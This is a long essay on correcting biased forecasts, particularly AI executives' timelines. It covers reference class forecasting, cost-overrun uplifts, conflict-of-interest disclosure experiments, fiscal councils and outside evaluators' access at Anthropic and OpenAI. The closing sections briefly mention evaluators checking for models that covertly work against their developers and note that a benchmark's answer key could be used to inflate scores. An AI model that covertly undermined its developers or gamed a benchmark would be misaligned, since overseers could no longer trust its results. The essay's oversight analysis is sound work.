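Averaging forecasts from more executives reduces their individual noise but not a bias they all share. Suppose the shared bias has a variance of 9 and each executive's independent noise has a variance of 16. After a listener subtracts the expected bias, the average of ten forecasts has an error variance of 9 + 16/10, or 10.6. Adding more executives can't bring it below 9.

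| Whom the listener hears | Standard deviation of his estimate (years) |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.0 |
| One executive | 3.8 |
| Ten executives with the same bias | 2.9 |
| Any number of executives with the same bias | At least 2.7 |
| One executive and one critic with an unrelated bias | 3.0 |

Adding one critic, whose bias the listener knows just as imprecisely, helps almost as much as adding nine executives. A listener who treated the ten executives' biases as unrelated would calculate a standard deviation of 1.5 years and be far too confident. Even a standard deviation of 2.9 years is probably too low for real executives, because they see the same research and talk to each other, so they share some of their noise too.

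### Estimating the bias from a record

If a forecaster has a record, a listener can estimate the bias by *regression*, which here means finding the straight line that best predicts outcomes from forecasts. Say a company forecast that four products would take 4, 8, 12 and 16 months, and they took 10, 14, 22 and 26. The best line is

outcome = 4 + 1.4 × forecast.

The line corrects a new forecast of 20 months to 32. Adding the products' average delay of 8 months to every forecast would give 28, but this is a cruder correction because it ignores that this company's delays grow with the length of the project. Four products are too few to make the line very reliable.

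A listener can use a forecaster's track record to recalibrate their probabilities. If events that the forecaster called 90% likely have happened 60% of the time, the listener can read the next "90%" as 60%.

The record has to include promises that are still unfulfilled, such as Musk's 2018 promise of full self-driving "next year". An ordinary regression would have to leave this promise out because it has no outcome yet, and that would remove one of Tesla's worst errors. Statisticians call such cases *censored*, and they have methods that use the delay so far as a lower bound on the final delay.

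### Borrowing other people's records

Many forecasters have no useful record of their own, so *reference class forecasting* uses the records of other people who attempted something similar. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky suggested the idea in 1979, and Bent Flyvbjerg turned it into a planning method. The planner picks a class of similar finished projects, works out how far each one missed its estimate, and decides where the new project is likely to fall in that distribution. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes an early use, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh.

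The last step depends on how much risk the planner will accept. *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (Oxford Global Projects, 2020), a report for Britain's Department for Transport, uses data on 977 road projects. The median road cost 16% more than its basic estimate, and 80% of roads overran by no more than 47%. If a new road's basic estimate is £100 million, a budget of £116 million has an even chance of being enough, and £147 million has an 80% chance. Among 5,303 IT projects, the median overrun was zero but the average was 42%, because a minority overran enormously. The median is therefore a poor guide to how badly the next IT project might go.

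The British government has required this kind of correction for large projects since 2003. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* sets default percentages, called uplifts, for departments without better data of their own.

| Type of project | Added to duration | Added to capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | 1–4% | 2–24% |
| Non-standard buildings | 2–39% | 4–51% |
| Standard civil engineering | 1–20% | 3–44% |
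| Non-standard civil engineering | 3–25% | 6–66% |
| Equipment and software development | 10–54% | 10–200% |

Planners start with the higher figure, which is the average past error at an early stage of planning, not the worst case. They can then reduce the uplift as they address the usual causes of overruns. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) gives the example of a non-standard civil engineering project estimated at £100 million, which the 66% uplift raises to £166 million. Spending £10 million to prevent a problem that would have cost £30 million raises the basic cost to £110 million and lowers the uplift to £36 million, for a total of £146 million.

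Those reductions can make a forecast too optimistic again, because a sponsor can claim to have dealt with risks that remain. The Treasury therefore asks for independent verification before anyone reduces an uplift. The Department for Transport's guidance, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, keeps some uplift even for projects whose planners have identified the risks well.

### Did the uplifts work?

British budgets became more accurate on average. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) covers 39 large transport projects that the government approved after 2003. They cost 5% more than budgeted on average, compared with 38% in an earlier study of 50 public projects. The budgets were supposed to be sufficient half the time, and 62% of the projects stayed within them. In the United States, where planners didn't use reference classes, budgets were supposed to be sufficient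 70% of the time, but only 53% of 68 projects stayed within them.

The fall from 38% to 5% probably exaggerates the effect. The earlier study covered many kinds of public project, while 35 of Park's 39 were roads. Park also measured overruns from a budget set after the design was complete, and costs often rise most before then. The American projects did not use the British method, yet they overran by only 7.7% on average when measured the same way, although their budgets included a larger safety margin. Park left out cancelled projects, which may have been among the worst.

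The results also don't show that sponsors became more candid. Park compared final costs with budgets that already included the uplift, so the sponsors' own estimates may have been as optimistic as before. An uplift can correct the average without identifying which projects will go over budget, and individual projects still ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over.

*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found mostly favourable but mixed results for the method. One study found that it beat two rival techniques only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. A long case study of a Danish public project found no improvement. A study of 57 dams financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some bad projects but also some good ones. A listener who rejects every optimistic forecast about AI runs the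 same risk of correcting too much.

The promoters of reference class forecasting are interested parties too. Oxford Global Projects concluded in its work for the Department for Transport that the method was best practice, and its *Rail Needs’ Assessment* (2020) advertises "our reference class forecasting tool" with an endorsement from Kahneman.

### When speakers expect a correction

Suppose a sponsor thinks a bridge will cost £150 million, and the government won't approve anything above £120 million. If the government takes estimates at face value, he says £120 million. If it adds 50% to every estimate, he says £80 million, and the corrected figure is £120 million again. The bridge still costs £150 million, which is 87.5% more than he said. If officials then add 87.5% to the next estimate, he can say £64 million and the corrected figure will still be £120 million. Cantarelli and colleagues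 cite several studies that warn of this kind of manipulation.

Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) describes a case where exaggeration continues although it fools nobody, as in Kartik's model of costly lies. Managers can raise this year's profit by giving up a larger amount of next year's, for instance by cutting spending on customers. Investors can't see the cuts but expect them, so they subtract the same amount from every manager's reported profits, including an honest one's.

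The waste can be large. Suppose the discount rate is 10%, a manager sells a tenth of her shares each year, and investors raise their forecast of future annual profits by 50 cents for every extra dollar of profit this year. By Stein's formula, she keeps shifting profit from next year to this year until the last extra dollar costs $1.83 of next year's profit, even though any dollar that costs more than $1.10 makes the company less valuable.

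Stein's model shows that speakers can exaggerate even when listeners discount their claims correctly. In the bridge example, a bigger discount also causes more exaggeration, but Stein's model doesn't show this. Whether it happens depends on the speaker's goals and on how much the speaker loses by lying.

Kahneman and Flyvbjerg disagreed about how well reference classes work against deliberate misreporting. According to Park, Flyvbjerg saw little potential for the method where politics was the main cause of the errors. Kahneman thought it would work there too, provided independent agencies did the checking, because it relies directly on past outcomes.

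Each may be right about a different version of the method. A sponsor can easily defeat a percentage added to his own estimate, as the bridge example shows. He has much less influence over a forecast that ignores his estimate. If similar bridges cost £30 million per 100 metres, a 500-metre bridge should cost about £150 million, whatever he says. But officials then also ignore anything he really knows about the site.

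### How far this carries over to AI

Oxford Global Projects considers 20 to 30 similar past projects enough for a useful reference class. No AI executive seems to have made even 20 forecasts about general AI that can be scored under a stable definition. Tesla's record on self-driving is longer, but delays at a car company may be a poor guide to delays in language models. The Treasury adds as much as 54% to the estimated duration of equipment and software projects, a category that includes "leading edge" work. The full adjustment would turn Suleyman's 18 months into about 28. But the Treasury designed that figure for projects with a manager and a contract, whereas Suleyman was forecasting what millions of employers and their software would do.

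Fusion power has the same problem, since nobody has built a commercial fusion plant. Cantarelli and colleagues mention researchers who propose using other projects of similar novelty and complexity instead. The equivalent for AGI might be past forecasts of major new technologies, but people would disagree about which technologies to include, and the result would depend heavily on that choice.

Even a long forecasting record is misleading if definitions change. If a company forecasts AGI by 2028 and then calls whatever it has built by that date AGI, the forecast will count as accurate in a regression. A listener should score the forecast as originally worded, or use a narrower one, such as Amodei's about the share of code written by AI, which can at least be measured.

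AI has also improved faster since 2024 than in the years before, so a correction based on older forecasts may no longer fit. Suppose events took twice as long as executives predicted in forecasts made up to 2023, and progress has since doubled in speed. If the executives still assume the old speed, their next forecasts will be about right, and a listener who doubles them will expect events to take twice as long as they do. But many executives have shortened their timelines because of the faster progress, so the old correction may still be needed, though there are too few outcomes since 2024 to tell.

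Because the size of the correction is partly a guess, people can easily apply it only to speakers they disagree with. The listener in the earlier example expects a milestone in 12 years, and he hears an executive say 3 years and a critic say 21. He expects the executive to be 4 years too early and the critic 4 years too late, and he is equally unsure about both. If he corrects both, he stays at 12 years. If he corrects only the executive and takes the critic's word, he arrives at 14.8. Another listener with the same starting estimate, who corrects only the critic, arrives at 9.2. Both of these one-sided listeners heard the same forecasts, and both will feel that they have allowed for bias.

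### A procedure for a new forecast

1. Write down your own estimate and how unsure you are, before reading the speaker's arguments.
2. Restate the forecast as an event and a date that someone could check. If you can't, don't move far.
3. Work out what the speaker gains if people believe it, and how often someone in that position would say it if it were false.
4. Look up the speaker's earlier forecasts, including those still unfulfilled. If there are only a few, add forecasts by similar people about similar things.
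5. Subtract the bias you expect, then move part of the way from your own estimate towards the result. Move less if you are guessing at the bias.
6. Treat people with the same interest and the same evidence as little more than one source.
7. Imagine someone with the opposite interest making the opposite forecast, and check that you would discount it as heavily.
8. Check separately any facts the speaker offers. They deserve whatever weight they would have coming from anyone else.

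Musk's forecast in December 2026 that Teslas would be able to drive themselves worldwide by the end of 2027 is an easy case. He has a very large stake in people believing it, and he has made similar forecasts almost every year whether or not they were true. A reader who gave worldwide self-driving by that date a 5% chance before he spoke should give it hardly more now, unless Tesla publishes evidence that would be convincing without his word.

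## Does disclosing a conflict of interest help?

Readers can correct a forecast for its author's stake only if they know what the stake is. Musk's is obvious, but readers may not know that a professor owns shares in an AI company, or that a chip maker paid for a think tank's report. Journals, regulators and broadcasters therefore often require experts to disclose conflicts of interest. In theory this should help listeners correct for bias, but in several experiments it left them worse off.

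### The coin jars

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had 147 Carnegie Mellon University students guess the value of six jars of coins, acting as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators received a written suggestion from an adviser, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in detail.

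Estimators earned $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the truth and less for larger errors. Some advisers earned money in the same way. Others earned more the further the estimator's guess was above the truth, up to $5.50. For one group of these conflicted advisers, estimators saw a note in large type below each suggestion describing the adviser's incentive. All advisers also privately recorded what they really thought each jar was worth, with a bonus for accuracy.

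| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
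| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised conflicted advisers' suggestions by another $4. Estimators who knew about the conflict moved further from the advice, but only by about $2.50, so their errors grew and their earnings fell by about a fifth. The increase in errors is unlikely to be due to chance, but the changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

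The average guess under disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly the jars' true average of $18.16, because the exaggerated advice happened to offset people's tendency to undervalue jars of coins. But individual guesses were widely scattered, and an accurate average can hide large errors. For example, guesses of $10 and $26 for an $18 jar average $18, but each is wrong by $8.

*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports a second experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those who had to disclose their conflict $255,000. Sunita Sah later replicated the study and again found that advisers exaggerated more when they disclosed. She found that disclosure had little or no effect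 on recipients' accuracy or on how much they discounted the advice, although recipients earned less with disclosure when she combined her data with the original study's. The evidence that disclosure can worsen advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that it harms the people who receive the advice.

### Why advice gets worse and listeners correct too little

An adviser who has disclosed a conflict of interest may feel less guilty about misleading the listener, which Cain and colleagues call *moral licensing*. She may also exaggerate because she expects the listener to discount her advice, just as the bridge sponsor lowers his estimate because officials will add 50%. Both motives lead to higher suggestions, so the coin-jar results can't be used to tell them apart.

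Listeners find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States, then 281 million, after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some were told that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high. Such warnings had no significant effect, and the suggestions still swayed the students' answers. Listeners also tend to think of a conflict of interest as conscious corruption, so they may not discount advice from someone who seems honest. An AI executive who says "of course, I'm biased" before giving a date for AGI may therefore benefit more from the admission than the audience does.

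### Pressure to follow advice people distrust

Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, offered members of the public a choice between two lotteries with small prizes, one of which nearly everyone in a pilot study had preferred. Each chooser met an adviser who would win a prize only if the chooser took the worse lottery. Requiring advisers to disclose this incentive raised the share of choosers who took the worse lottery from 42% to 76%, even though they trusted the advice less. The choosers said they felt uncomfortable refusing and wanted to help the adviser. With larger prizes, disclosure raised the share from 30% to 75%.

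Later experiments varied who disclosed the conflict and whether the adviser was watching.

| Experiment | How the chooser learned of the conflict | Where they chose | Took the worse lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | From the adviser | In front of the adviser | 77% |
| Fourth | From the researchers, and the adviser knew this | In front of the adviser | 60% |
| Fourth | From the researchers, without the adviser knowing | In front of the adviser | 43% |
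| Fifth | Did not learn of it | In private | 12% |
| Fifth | From the adviser | In private | 42% |
| Fifth | From the adviser | In front of the adviser | 71% |
| Fifth | The same people, reconsidering | After the adviser had left | 41% |

Disclosure by a third party, privacy and time to reconsider all reduced the pressure. But people who chose in private still did worse with disclosure than without it. This comparison gave disclosure little chance to help, because choosers could see all the prizes and work out which lottery was better without a warning, whereas a reader of an AI forecast can't check it so easily.

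The experiment also found some evidence of moral licensing. Advisers whose partners took the worse lottery could privately pick either one for themselves. Of those who had kept quiet about the conflict, 33% picked the better lottery, compared with 62% of those who had disclosed it. The advisers who kept quiet may have been trying to convince themselves that their advice was sound. With larger prizes, the gap was smaller and could have been due to chance.

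*Insinuation Anxiety* (2018) adds that people can also feel pressure to follow advice after a disclosure because refusing it can look like accusing the adviser of dishonesty. Someone reading an executive's forecast in a newspaper is unlikely to feel this pressure, but a minister who hears the forecast in person might, and would do better to decide after the executive has left.

### When disclosure helps

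The advisers in these experiments couldn't avoid the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) also tested advisers who could refuse it. Advisers knew how many of the 900 dots in a grid were filled, while the people they advised could see only nine. In the first experiment, nobody could refuse the conflict, and disclosure again made the advice worse. Advice was on average 92 dots too high with disclosure and 29 too high without it.

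In the next experiment, advisers could choose between a reward for accurate guesses and a larger one for guesses that were far too high. The larger reward created a conflict of interest, and 63% of advisers chose it when they didn't have to disclose their choice, compared with 33% when they did. With disclosure, the average suggestion fell from 62 dots too high to 8, and the share of people who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. Advisers who turned down the larger reward earned less, and most gave ethical reasons for their choice.

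In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, voluntary disclosure worked nearly as well as mandatory disclosure. The share of advisers who accepted the conflict was 39% with no disclosure, 23% with voluntary disclosure and 16% with mandatory disclosure. However, the researchers told recipients whenever an adviser had declined to disclose. Outside a laboratory, people often don't notice that a disclosure is missing.

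Sah (2019), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms*, found that disclosure reduced advisers' bias when they thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it when they thought the norm was to look after themselves. AI forecasters have no agreed professional code, so it isn't clear whether disclosure would reduce or increase their bias. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, studied coin-jar advisers with reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

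Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that experiments favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain is defending his own research, but the objection is relevant to AI. An executive who discloses his shares and sincerely believes his timeline gives no sign of lying, so listeners may not discount his forecast enough.

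### The reform of stock analysts' research

Before 2002, American stock analysts rarely advised anyone to sell. Cain notes that "buy" ratings outnumbered "sell" ratings by about 50 to 1 at the end of the 1990s, and that 11 of the 16 analysts covering Enron rated it a "buy" or "strong buy" less than a month before it filed for bankruptcy. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Do the Wall Street Settlements Sell Some Investors Short?*, investigators found that analysts' pay often depended on their willingness to play down the risks of shares their banks were selling.

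New rules in 2002 required analysts to disclose their firms' banking ties to the companies they covered, and made firms publish what share of their ratings were "buy", "hold" and "sell". The rules also banned paying analysts for specific banking deals. In April 2003 ten of the largest firms agreed to a settlement that separated analysts from bankers more strictly.

Analysts' recommendations improved in some respects after the reforms. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that optimistic ratings became less frequent and more informative. In 2012 the GAO, Congress's auditor, reviewed the research and concluded that the reforms were generally associated with better recommendations.

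These studies can't show how much of the improvement came from disclosure, because the disclosure rules and the limits on pay took effect at almost the same time. Share prices had also crashed, which would have made analysts less optimistic anyway. Older evidence suggests that information alone did little for small investors. The prospectus for each share sale in Michaely and Womack's study already named the underwriter, yet small investors in Malmendier and Shanthikumar's data still took recommendations at face value. The limits on pay may therefore have mattered more, though firms may also have issued fewer "buys" because having to publish their ratings embarrassed them.

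Professional investors may not have needed the disclosures. *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* (Agrawal and Chen, 2008) found that share prices and trading volumes responded as if the market already discounted conflicted analysts' opinions properly, even during the boom of the late 1990s. Small investors still seem to need more than a disclosure. After the settlement, analysts began to label their favourite shares "top picks". *Who Benefits from Analyst "Top Picks"?* found that these shares were more likely to belong to banking clients, and that institutions, unlike small investors, could tell the good picks from the bad ones. Despite the conflicts, top picks were still more valuable on average than ordinary "buy" ratings.

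### Who paid for FrontierMath?

The research institute Epoch AI created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. When Epoch announced it in November 2024, the public didn't know that OpenAI had paid for it. In December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published the following month, explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was holding back. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Epoch asked before the November announcement and received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, it disclosed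 the partnership but not OpenAI's ownership of the problems or access to them.

Epoch accepted some of the blame. Its contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but many of them didn't know. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the contractor's post that publicized the complaint, says most contributors thought that the problems and answers would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test.

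OpenAI's access to the answers mattered more than its money. A company with the answers could train a model on them, or use them to choose which version to announce. Epoch's staff said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, but outsiders couldn't check this. The 50 withheld solutions offer a better safeguard. Suppose a model solves 25% of the other 250 problems but only 8% of these 50. If both sets are equally hard, chance would rarely produce a gap this large, so readers would have reason to suspect that the model had benefited from the known answers. OpenAI could still undermine this test, because it receives the 50 problem statements and could pay mathematicians to solve them.

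Readers who knew only about the funding would not have known to ask for this comparison. Epoch promised to publish both sponsorship and data access agreements in future, and to tell contributors about them before they take part.

### What AI experts have to disclose

There is no common disclosure standard for people who make public forecasts about AI. The strictest requirements come from institutions that already had rules for other subjects.

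- **Journals:** Most high-quality medical and science journals require authors to disclose conflicts, according to Maderer (2019), in *Study*, a Carnegie Mellon news release. The standard form for medical journals covers shares, grants and consulting fees from the past three years. But the research Maderer describes found that these disclosures had no effect on peer reviewers' judgments, even when authors reported a conflict.
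- **Think tanks:** American law doesn't generally require them to name their donors publicly, so practice varies. Epoch AI lists donations of $70,000 or more.
- **Expert panels:** The EU's AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of AI providers and to publish a declaration of interests. Other panels set their own rules.
- **News outlets:** Some broadcasters have long required stock analysts to disclose conflicts on air. Outlets can have conflicts of their own, and Vox, for example, tells readers of its AI coverage that its parent company has a partnership with OpenAI.

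Even a good list of donors can leave out something important. Epoch's list shows that Coefficient Giving has given it about $48 million since 2022, nearly half of it in October 2026. It doesn't mention that Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's major backer, was an early investor in Anthropic.

A disclosure of former employment can easily mislead. "Formerly of OpenAI" doesn't show whether the speaker still owns OpenAI shares, as Kokotajlo did after he resigned. The phrase may also make the speaker more persuasive. *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (Sah, Malaviya and Thompson, 2018) found that disclosing a conflict could make readers trust a blogger's expertise more, although the effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure.

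A useful disclosure would let a reader work out the direction and rough size of the stake. "Shares in Anthropic make up a third of my savings" does this, while "The author may have financial interests in technology companies" does not. An editor could print the disclosure beside the forecast so that the speaker doesn't control how it is framed. The head of an AI company can't avoid having a stake, so disclosure may do little to make his forecasts more honest. But an academic or an evaluator can turn down shares or a grant, and is more likely to do so if a disclosure rule is in place before the offer.

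## Do independent forecasting institutions reduce the bias?

Under disclosure, someone with a stake still makes the forecast. To counter over-optimism in their budgets, many governments have gone further and given the forecasting to someone else. An *independent forecasting institution* makes or checks forecasts and has some protection from the people who gain by the result. Economists call those that deal with public budgets *fiscal councils*. Many were set up after the 2008–9 financial crisis, and a count on VoxEU, a website where economists publish, put the total at about 40.

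### How governments protect a forecaster

Britain created the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010. The chancellor, who runs the Treasury, picks its chair but needs the consent of a committee of MPs to appoint or dismiss them. The Treasury pays for the OBR and normally settles its budget several years ahead. By law the OBR has a right to government information and must publish regular forecasts and an annual review of its errors. The chancellor normally adopts its forecast and must explain to Parliament any decision not to.

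The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) works for Congress, whose leaders appoint its director for four years. The White House publishes its own forecasts, so legislators can compare the two. The Dutch equivalent, the CPB, has much less formal protection. It belongs to the economics ministry and relies on a reputation built since 1945. Dutch governments base their budgets on its forecasts anyway, and many parties ask it to cost their manifestos before an election.

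Chile asks panels of outside economists for the two numbers a finance minister would be most tempted to inflate, the economy's trend growth and the long-run price of copper. For copper, the ministry drops the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. Suppose four experts expect $3.00, $3.10, $3.20 and $3.30 a pound, and a fifth, who wants more public spending, says $6. The plain average is $3.72, but the trimmed average is $3.20. Trimming doesn't help if most of the panel leans the same way, and the ministry chooses the panel.

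### What the councils changed

Frankel and Schreger (2013) found less bias in official forecasts from euro countries that had an independent institution providing forecasts. Their working paper, *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts in the Eurozone and Fiscal Rules* (2012), found that independent budget forecasts reduced over-optimism when a country's deficit was above the 3% limit, which is when governments had the most reason to promise a quick improvement. Using data on 26 countries from 1998 to 2010, Xavier Debrun and Tidiane Kinda found more accurate budget projections where there was a fiscal council.

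*Independent Fiscal Councils* (Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues, 2018) uses a larger set of councils and finds that they are associated with more accurate and less optimistic budget forecasts. It calls this evidence tentative because most of the councils are young and they differ a lot from one another.

Countries that want honest budgets are also more likely to create a fiscal council, so their forecasts might have been less biased even without one. Frankel and Schreger's result for countries above the 3% limit doesn't rule this out, since a candid government would also be less tempted to forecast an improvement it didn't expect. A better test would follow countries that were required to create a council. The European Union imposed this requirement on most of its members after the crisis, though a reluctant government can comply by setting up a small body that only endorses the ministry's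 numbers.

A government could get some of the benefit of an independent forecasting institution without creating one, by having its finance ministry use the average of private forecasts. *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts* found that official forecasts in 31 countries were generally more over-optimistic than private ones. The further an official forecast was above the private ones, the more likely it was to prove too high.

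Britain allows a direct comparison between government and independent forecasts. In March 2010 the Treasury forecast growth of 3% to 3.5% for 2011. In June the new Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecast 2.6%. The economy grew by only about 1% to 1.5%, so the OBR's error was roughly a third smaller. This may overstate the benefit of independence, because the OBR had three more months of news, and the incoming government could benefit from a gloomy forecast that it could blame on its predecessor. Later that month, after the new government's first budget, the OBR forecast borrowing of £20 billion in 2015–16, but the actual figure was about £75 billion. Long-run averages before and after 2010 are hard to compare, because the Treasury's record ends with the financial crisis and the OBR's includes the pandemic.

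An independent fiscal council can remove a minister's reason to exaggerate, but its economists can still make very large errors. In January 2001, the CBO, which had no tax cut to promote, projected surpluses of $5.6 trillion over ten years. The projection was wrong partly because the CBO must assume that laws will not change, and Congress went on to cut taxes. But the CBO also failed to foresee the recession.

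Governments can also take the independence away. Hungary's government effectively dismantled its fiscal council at the end of 2010, after the council criticised its budget. In September 2022 the British government announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without publishing an OBR forecast. Investors sold government bonds heavily, partly because the forecast was missing. Parliament has since passed a law that lets the OBR assess very large tax and spending decisions even if the chancellor doesn't ask.

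### The nearest equivalents in AI

AI has no equivalent of the UK's Office for Budget Responsibility. The organisations that have inside access to AI companies mostly measure what models can do now, and those that make forecasts mostly work from public information.

METR takes donations but no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. The companies do give it a lot of free use of their models, which it needs for its work. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in funding commitments in the six months to August 2026. Epoch AI also relies mainly on donors, but its *Funders* shows a more commercial organisation. It has done projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and it aims to charge at least as much as an industry consultant. It says it chooses partners partly by whether it will keep editorial control. It also holds some AI and chip shares.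 It argues that any gains would come when its work matters most, but they would also come when investors became more enthusiastic about AI.

| Body | Who pays | Access to models | What it produces | Who can limit publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors; a contract with the EU's AI Office | Each company decides | Tests of AI agents; reviews of companies' risk reports | The company, under terms that vary |
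| Epoch AI | Mostly donors; some company contracts | Public models; companies for some tests | Data on trends; benchmarks such as FrontierMath | Sponsors, if a contract allows it |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Companies, by voluntary agreement | Tests of dangerous abilities and safeguards | The government, and companies through confidentiality terms |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Donors, chiefly Coefficient Giving | Needs none | Surveys of experts and superforecasters | No AI company |
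| International AI Safety Report | Chiefly the British government | Needs none | Reviews of published research | Its writers decide, with advice from experts whom governments nominate |

These bodies are less independent of one another than they appear in the table. The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports both METR and Epoch, and METR lists the AI Security Institute among its funders. If their donors mostly favour people who expect rapid progress, the bodies may share that bias. The AI Security Institute also depends on ministers, who in 2025 renamed it from the AI Safety Institute and said it would not work on bias or free speech.

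### METR at Anthropic

The September pledges were meant to give evaluators more of what a fiscal council has, but the early negotiations were not encouraging. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

By 15 October, Anthropic had agreed to give METR much more access. Six METR employees have company laptops, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

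Five days later METR published a review that it had written under older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed it. The company removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. Even an unused veto can influence a review, because the reviewers know about it while they write.

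A second review, published in November, is better evidence that outside access can correct a claim made by an interested party. One of the thresholds that Anthropic judges for itself is meant to give early warning of AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but concludes that they had plausibly already crossed this threshold.

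METR also estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably caused most of the speed-up. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the estimate doesn't appear to come from the evaluators' prior expectations. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers can't see the evidence that matters most for whether the speed-up will continue. Mowshowitz's guess that AI might be fully automating its own development within a year depends on the speed-up continuing.

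Anthropic's other arrangements are weaker. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's work on biological weapons, needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. Yet Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture for its evaluation, and the two run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture would risk that business as well as the evaluation contract if it published a damaging finding. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued against such ties in an open letter.

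### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman had promised evaluators "employee-like access" too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, but the terms of their access fall well short of what he promised.

- **Transluce**, a nonprofit, agreed to spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. It takes no payment. OpenAI approves its staff, decides requests for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says plainly that this is not comparable to an employee's access.
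- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They are looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers.
- **METR** plans to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and its monitoring. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) found a footnote in which OpenAI admits that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but anyone can read the footnote.
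- **Goodfire** studies the inner workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Transluce can't publish its results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a board committee will see the results. This is a serious gap, because METR's work at Anthropic suggests that much of the acceleration shows up in unreleased models.

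Assessors also have limited access to OpenAI's employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list, and that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

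In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. Two of them said, either to CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) or in public writing, that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Even if OpenAI is right, employees who are afraid to talk will tell evaluators less.

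Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo did win the right to tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, which is valuable because readers will then at least know that something is missing.

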